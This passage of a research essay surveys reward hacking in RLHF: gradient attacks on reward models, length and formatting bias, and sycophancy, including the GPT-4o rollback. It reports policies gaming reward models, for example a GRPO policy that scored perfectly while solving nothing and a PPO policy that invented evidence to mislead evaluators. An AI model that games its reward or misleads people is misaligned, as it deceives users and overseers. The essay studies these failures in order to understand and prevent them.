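I don't think the last column proves that choosing fluent replacements works better than following the gradient. Replacing words with plausible ones can make a bad response better, in which case the higher score is not an error. The random attack also edited single characters while the gradient attack swapped whole tokens, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient. The gradient might matter more in a search for extreme scores than in these attacks, which only had to outscore one better response.

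Still, there is reason to expect the savings to be small. *ADAPT* (2026) examined the same kind of gradient-guided search, used instead to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. Among the candidate swaps that the search tried, the helpful ones were spread almost evenly through the gradient's ranking. They would have clustered at the top if the gradient predicted the effect of each swap well. This agrees with Renard and colleagues' finding that gradients are a poor guide until implausible words are filtered out.

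Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, used both gradients and reinforcement learning against process reward models, which score each step of a mathematical solution. They first used the gradient to find tokens that would raise the score of flawed solutions. Against a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding 100 tokens raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. Adding one token raised it only to 0.29, but adding one free embedding vector, which need not match any token, raised it substantially. This supports the worry that reward models can be fooled by inputs no text can produce. The attack barely worked against a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, and it lowered the score given by a Qwen model of that size.

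GRPO then exploited the same Qwen reward model using only its scores. Within 100 training steps the policy had a perfect score and no correct answers, because it had learned to write only a sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The gradient attack had a harder task because it could only add tokens to a solution that already contained a mistake, and this reward model scores a solution by its worst step. The policy could leave out the mathematics altogether. An optimizer's freedom to change the text can therefore matter more than its access to the reward model's gradient.

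### Training reward models on the errors

If deliberate searches find the same errors that ordinary training exploits, correcting those errors should delay overoptimization. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of their adversarial responses to the reward model's training data, each paired with an ordinary response marked as better, and retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their search no longer succeeded.

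This retraining let RLHF run up to three times as long without visible hacking. In the test with a gold reward model, however, the policies' best gold reward was only slightly higher than before, so the main benefit was a longer period in which training could safely be stopped. The procedure also tripled the compute needed for RLHF. Adding many more adversarial examples made the policies worse, possibly because the examples were too alike.

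Other defences also helped. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models on a mixture of attacks, including gradient-guided swaps. Policies trained on these reward models drifted less per token, and an AI judge preferred their responses in 46% of comparisons and the alternatives in about 40–43%, with the rest ties. Because the attacks were mixed, we can't tell how much the gradient-guided examples contributed. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, restricted their search to fluent text and also made reward models more robust without reducing their accuracy. Li and colleagues retrained a judge on the strings they had found. On a mathematics benchmark, 5 of 10 GRPO runs collapsed into fooling the original judge, but none did with the retrained one.

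These gains suggest that normal training exploits some of the reward model's errors near ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues propose training reward models on their gibberish too, but haven't tested it. If a normal policy's starting point keeps it away from such text, that training should make the reward model harder to attack but do little to delay ordinary overoptimization.

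## Length, formatting and flattery: what sampled policies exploit in practice

When policies in ordinary RLHF exploit a reward model, they tend to write longer answers, format them more heavily or agree too readily with the user, and they seldom end up writing gibberish. Some of the starting model's samples are already long, heavily formatted or too agreeable, so sampling can't delay these exploits by making them hard to find.

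### Longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of PPO's reward gain comes from length. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons. In WebGPT, people had rated the answers, in Stack, upvotes ranked the technical answers, and in RLCD, a model had written the better and worse replies under opposite instructions. They then sorted responses by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the reward before and after PPO within each bin.

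| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
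| Win rate over the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure is less reliable than it looks, because few WebGPT answers after PPO were as short as the starting model's, so few bins contained both. When the researchers tripled the KL coefficient, the lengths overlapped more and the share was 15%. Longer answers can also be more informative, so some of the gain from length may be real.

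For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that was highest at a target length. A panel of OpenAI models rated the resulting policies about as good as those trained on the learned reward. The panel's preference for long answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the length-trained answers averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive padding, so that the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description. Without the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

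The reward models favored longer answers much more strongly than the preference data did. In the WebGPT data, the longer answer won only slightly more than half the time, yet the correlation between length and reward was 0.72. The reward model learned little from most comparisons, and the longer answer had won in most of those it learned easily. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

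Tripling the KL penalty coefficient cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, but it barely changed the length of Stack answers and left RLCD answers slightly longer. Changing the data sometimes worked better. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack comparisons so that longer answers had no advantage, and PPO then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's. These answers beat those from standard PPO 57% of the time. Balancing the RLCD data in the same way still left the reward model's correlation with length at 0.62.

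Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the reward model instead. Theirs has two outputs, one for quality, $r^Q$, and one for length, $r^L$. The sum of the two learns from preferences in the usual way, while an extra loss term,

$$|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L),$$

separates them. Here $L$ is the number of tokens and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of responses. Minimizing this term pushes information about length out of $r^Q$ and into $r^L$. The researchers then discard $r^L$ and train the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

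This reduced the rank correlation between reward and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. At similar response lengths, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to ones trained with PPO on an ordinary reward model, and so did student raters in a smaller test.

Some of the bias towards longer responses remained, though. When people had preferred the shorter of two responses, the quality score was higher for that response only 45% of the time, compared with 39% for the ordinary reward model. People preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. Together, these figures imply that the quality score was higher for the longer response in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary reward model. This may be because the loss removes the correlation across responses to different prompts, while a policy can gain from differences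 between responses to the same prompt.

Chen and colleagues also tried to control length by tuning PPO. A larger KL coefficient kept answers shorter but also held the policy near its starting point and lowered its win score. A tighter limit on the size of each update raised the win score at a given length by about 2.5 points. Gao and colleagues had found that this limit seemed to have more effect than the explicit KL penalty. Both length studies used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so their exact figures may not hold for newer reward models.

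### Bold type, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) measured formatting bias by collecting responses that contained a feature such as bold type, making copies without it, and asking several evaluators to choose between the two versions. An evaluator with no bias would choose the formatted version about half the time.

| Evaluator | Chose bold | Chose lists | Chose emojis |
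|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Pairwise preference model, 8 billion parameters | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% |
| FsfairX reward model, 8 billion | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM reward model, 8 billion | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |

Six of the seven evaluators tested favoured bold type, but they differed on emojis. A policy would therefore learn to use emojis when trained with one reward model and to avoid them when trained with another. People voting on a public chatbot comparison site also tended to choose responses with bold type and lists, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. This preference isn't necessarily a mistake, because formatting can make an answer easier to read.

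A reward model can pick up such a bias from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every training comparison that contained a list, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time. They then added comparisons in which the version with a list always won. The figure rose to 71.5% when these made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 comparisons, and to 77.5% when they made up 0.7%. The same share of comparisons favouring bold type raised the preference for it from 57.5% to 88%.

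They next trained policies against a reward model biased towards both features. One DPO run used responses sampled once from the starting model, while another drew new samples from the updated policy in each of three rounds. Both runs had the same total number of reward queries. The second policy ended up using much more bold type and many more lists than the first. After one round, with a third of the data, it was already about as biased as the first policy was at the end of training. PPO, which samples from the current policy too, also amplified the biases more than the first run did.

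Fresh samples made exploitation worse here, which complicates the case for on-policy training. In *RL's Razor*, training on the policy's own samples kept it close to the starting model. That doesn't rule out exploitation, because a policy can exploit a reward model through a habit it already has, without moving far.

ODIN's two-output design can also reduce formatting bias. With an adjustment for features that appear in few responses, it lowered a reward model's preference for bold type from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy. Deleting every comparison that contained either feature also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

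### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 label each pair of responses on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, then used a statistical model to predict people's choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance that people preferred a response by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also rewarded truthfulness.

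Later work suggests this pressure is even weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and finds that preferred responses were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They drew up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model and kept the one with the highest score, which corresponds to a divergence of at most 2.5 nats. As the number of samples grew, the chosen responses gave more flattering feedback on arguments that the user claimed to like, but became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely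 to repeat users' mistakes about poems. The prompts and starting models differed, so we can't attribute this reversal to the optimizer. But it shows that a reward model's biases don't by themselves determine what a policy will exploit.

A harder test paired each of 266 common misconceptions with a persuasive response that agreed with the user. The preference model scored this response above a short correction 95% of the time. It usually favoured a detailed correction over the persuasive response, but for the hardest misconceptions it chose the persuasive response 45% of the time. The researchers also sampled 4,096 responses per misconception from a model told to be sycophantic. For the hardest misconceptions, the preference model's top choice was sycophantic about 75% of the time, while a perfect judge would have had to choose a sycophantic one only about 25% of the time.

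Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) traced how this happens by running three sycophancy benchmarks on each of three open model families whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and sometimes lowered it by more than 5 points.

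Those developers used DPO or a similar method for preference training, so the results don't measure how far PPO would exploit a reward model. One of the largest increases also came after preference training. In the OLMo 3 family, agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, partly disagree. Across 13 checkpoints, they found that base models rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every checkpoint with further training did. On a similar benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that base models abandoned correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. Base models don't reliably hold a conversation, so the prompts and scoring may explain the difference. Either way, a policy that starts reinforcement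 learning after supervised fine-tuning will usually produce many sycophantic samples from the start.

### Why common habits come first

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how the best KL-penalized policy changes the frequency of any trait. Suppose a share $p$ of the starting model's responses to a prompt have the trait, and that these score $\Delta$ higher on average than the others. If the price $\beta$ of KL divergence is high, the share changes by about

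$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}.$$

With $\Delta=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, a trait found in half the responses becomes about 2.5 percentage points more common, while one found in 1% gains about 0.1 points. The change is also small for a trait that nearly every response already has, which may be one reason preference training added little to sycophancy scores near 90%.

The sign of the change depends only on $\Delta$, so even a slight bias pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-n. In both cases, optimization amplifies a trait that the samples already contain.

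The price in KL divergence is also low. If training raises the trait's share from $p$ to $q$ and changes nothing else, the divergence is

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

The table below shows the KL divergence needed to raise the share of responses with a trait to 95%. The last column shows the reward advantage that would make the resulting policy optimal at $\beta=0.1$, assuming that the trait adds the same amount of reward to every response that has it.

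| Starting share | Samples needed to see it once, on average | KL divergence | Reward advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 nats | 0.29 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.0 nats | 0.51 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.2 nats | 0.75 |
| One in a million | 1,000,000 | 12.9 nats | 1.68 |

For any $\beta$, a one-in-a-million exploit needs almost six times the reward advantage that a trait found in half of the responses needs. But the exploit appears in samples 500,000 times less often. The KL penalty therefore favours common exploits over rare ones, but the difference in how often the policy can learn from them is far larger.

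Increasing length also takes little KL divergence. If response lengths follow a normal distribution, making responses one standard deviation longer on average can take as little as 0.5 nats. The average response is then longer than 84% of the original ones, and at $\beta=0.1$ the KL penalty is only 0.05. Real training uses more KL than this minimum.

A policy can also learn these habits gradually, as with hedging words, because each extra paragraph or compliment may earn slightly more reward.

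### Milder than gibberish, but harder to notice

Someone who believes that sampling protects reward models could accept all this and reply that a long or flattering answer is still much better than gibberish. For length, the evidence mostly supports this reply. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, training with the ordinary reward model made answers longer without making the model noticeably less capable. Scores on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.3 points of the starting model's.

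Flattery can do more harm than excess length or formatting. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which the company treated as a safety concern.

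OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the primary signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Its first statement, reproduced on OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. But OpenAI called its account an early assessment. The update combined several changes, including ones to memory and data freshness, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that removed them one at a time.

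The analysis by Shapira and colleagues suggests how a modest change in weights could have had this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the primary signal scores sycophantic responses 1 point below others, and user ratings score them 2 points above. With weights of 80% and 20%, sycophantic responses score 0.4 points lower overall, so training makes them rarer. With weights of 60% and 40%, they score 0.2 points higher, so training makes them more common, even though neither signal has changed.

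The counter-reply is that fluent exploits are harder to notice, so more of them reach users. OpenAI's experience supports this. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small test seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no evaluation for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Once the release was complete, though, the problem became clear to the public in about two days.

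Unlike gibberish, flattery is hard to detect from a single response. Praise for a poem may be sincere or sycophantic, and reading the poem may not be enough to tell which. Sharma and colleagues detected flattery by asking for feedback on the same text twice, once with a hint that the user liked it and once without.

AI judges may not reveal this exploitation either, because they can share the reward model's biases. GPT-4 favors bold type and lists, so a policy that exploited the same biases in a reward model could also raise its win rate as judged by GPT-4.

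Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether PPO makes wrong answers more convincing to people. In one task, models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers. In another, they wrote programs. Human evaluators had 3 minutes to check an answer or 10 minutes to check a program.

| Task and reward | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before PPO | After PPO |
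|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after PPO, but the share that were correct barely rose. The policy that answered questions about stories learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the evaluators' own tests. Wen and colleagues argue that a developer can reject a bad output if only the reward model scores it too highly, but may not catch one that also convinces people.

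*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique from the blog track of ICLR, a machine learning conference, identifies serious problems with the story experiments. The code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story at all, so it could reward a persuasive argument but couldn't check it against the text. Because of these two problems, the policy could hardly have learned anything except persuasion.

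The critics reran the experiment that used the general reward model, this time with a newer policy model and with the full story given to both models. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during PPO, whereas it hadn't improved in the original setup. The newer model or a change in prompting could have caused part of the gain, so the critics also ran the new setup with the stories cut again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy then stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as reward rose. The critics found that the code had also cut short about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't retrain the programming policy, repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other story experiment.

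Their result suggests that a policy exploits a reward model less when honest improvement also raises its reward. This weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it doesn't show that fluent exploits are easier to spot. The GPT-4o episode is better evidence on how hard they are to spot, though it is a single case with an uncertain cause.

### What deployed models can't reveal

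Nobody has released two chatbots that differ only in whether they were trained by sampling or with the reward model's input gradient. We therefore can't infer from the behavior of deployed models whether sampling slowed exploitation, or by how much.

The absence of gibberish in released models is also weak evidence that sampling prevents it. Developers check their models before release and would discard one that produced nonsense, but they might release one that had become a little too agreeable. The exploits in released models would therefore be mostly fluent even if sampling offered no protection against gibberish.

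It is also hard to tell from a released model which stage of training caused a behaviour. A sycophantic answer could come from supervised fine-tuning, from labellers who really preferred agreement, or from a reward model that exaggerated a weak preference. Only the last is clearly an exploit, meaning a response that the reward model scores above its worth to the people whose judgements trained it.

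A policy trained with the input gradient would probably also exploit common habits early, because the pathwise gradient has the same factor of $p$. It might be worse than a sampled policy at learning that longer responses score higher. Sampling compares the scores of short and long responses directly, whereas the gradient estimates how the score would change if other words replaced those in the response. The gradient can't estimate what another paragraph would add, because that paragraph wasn't in the reward model's input.
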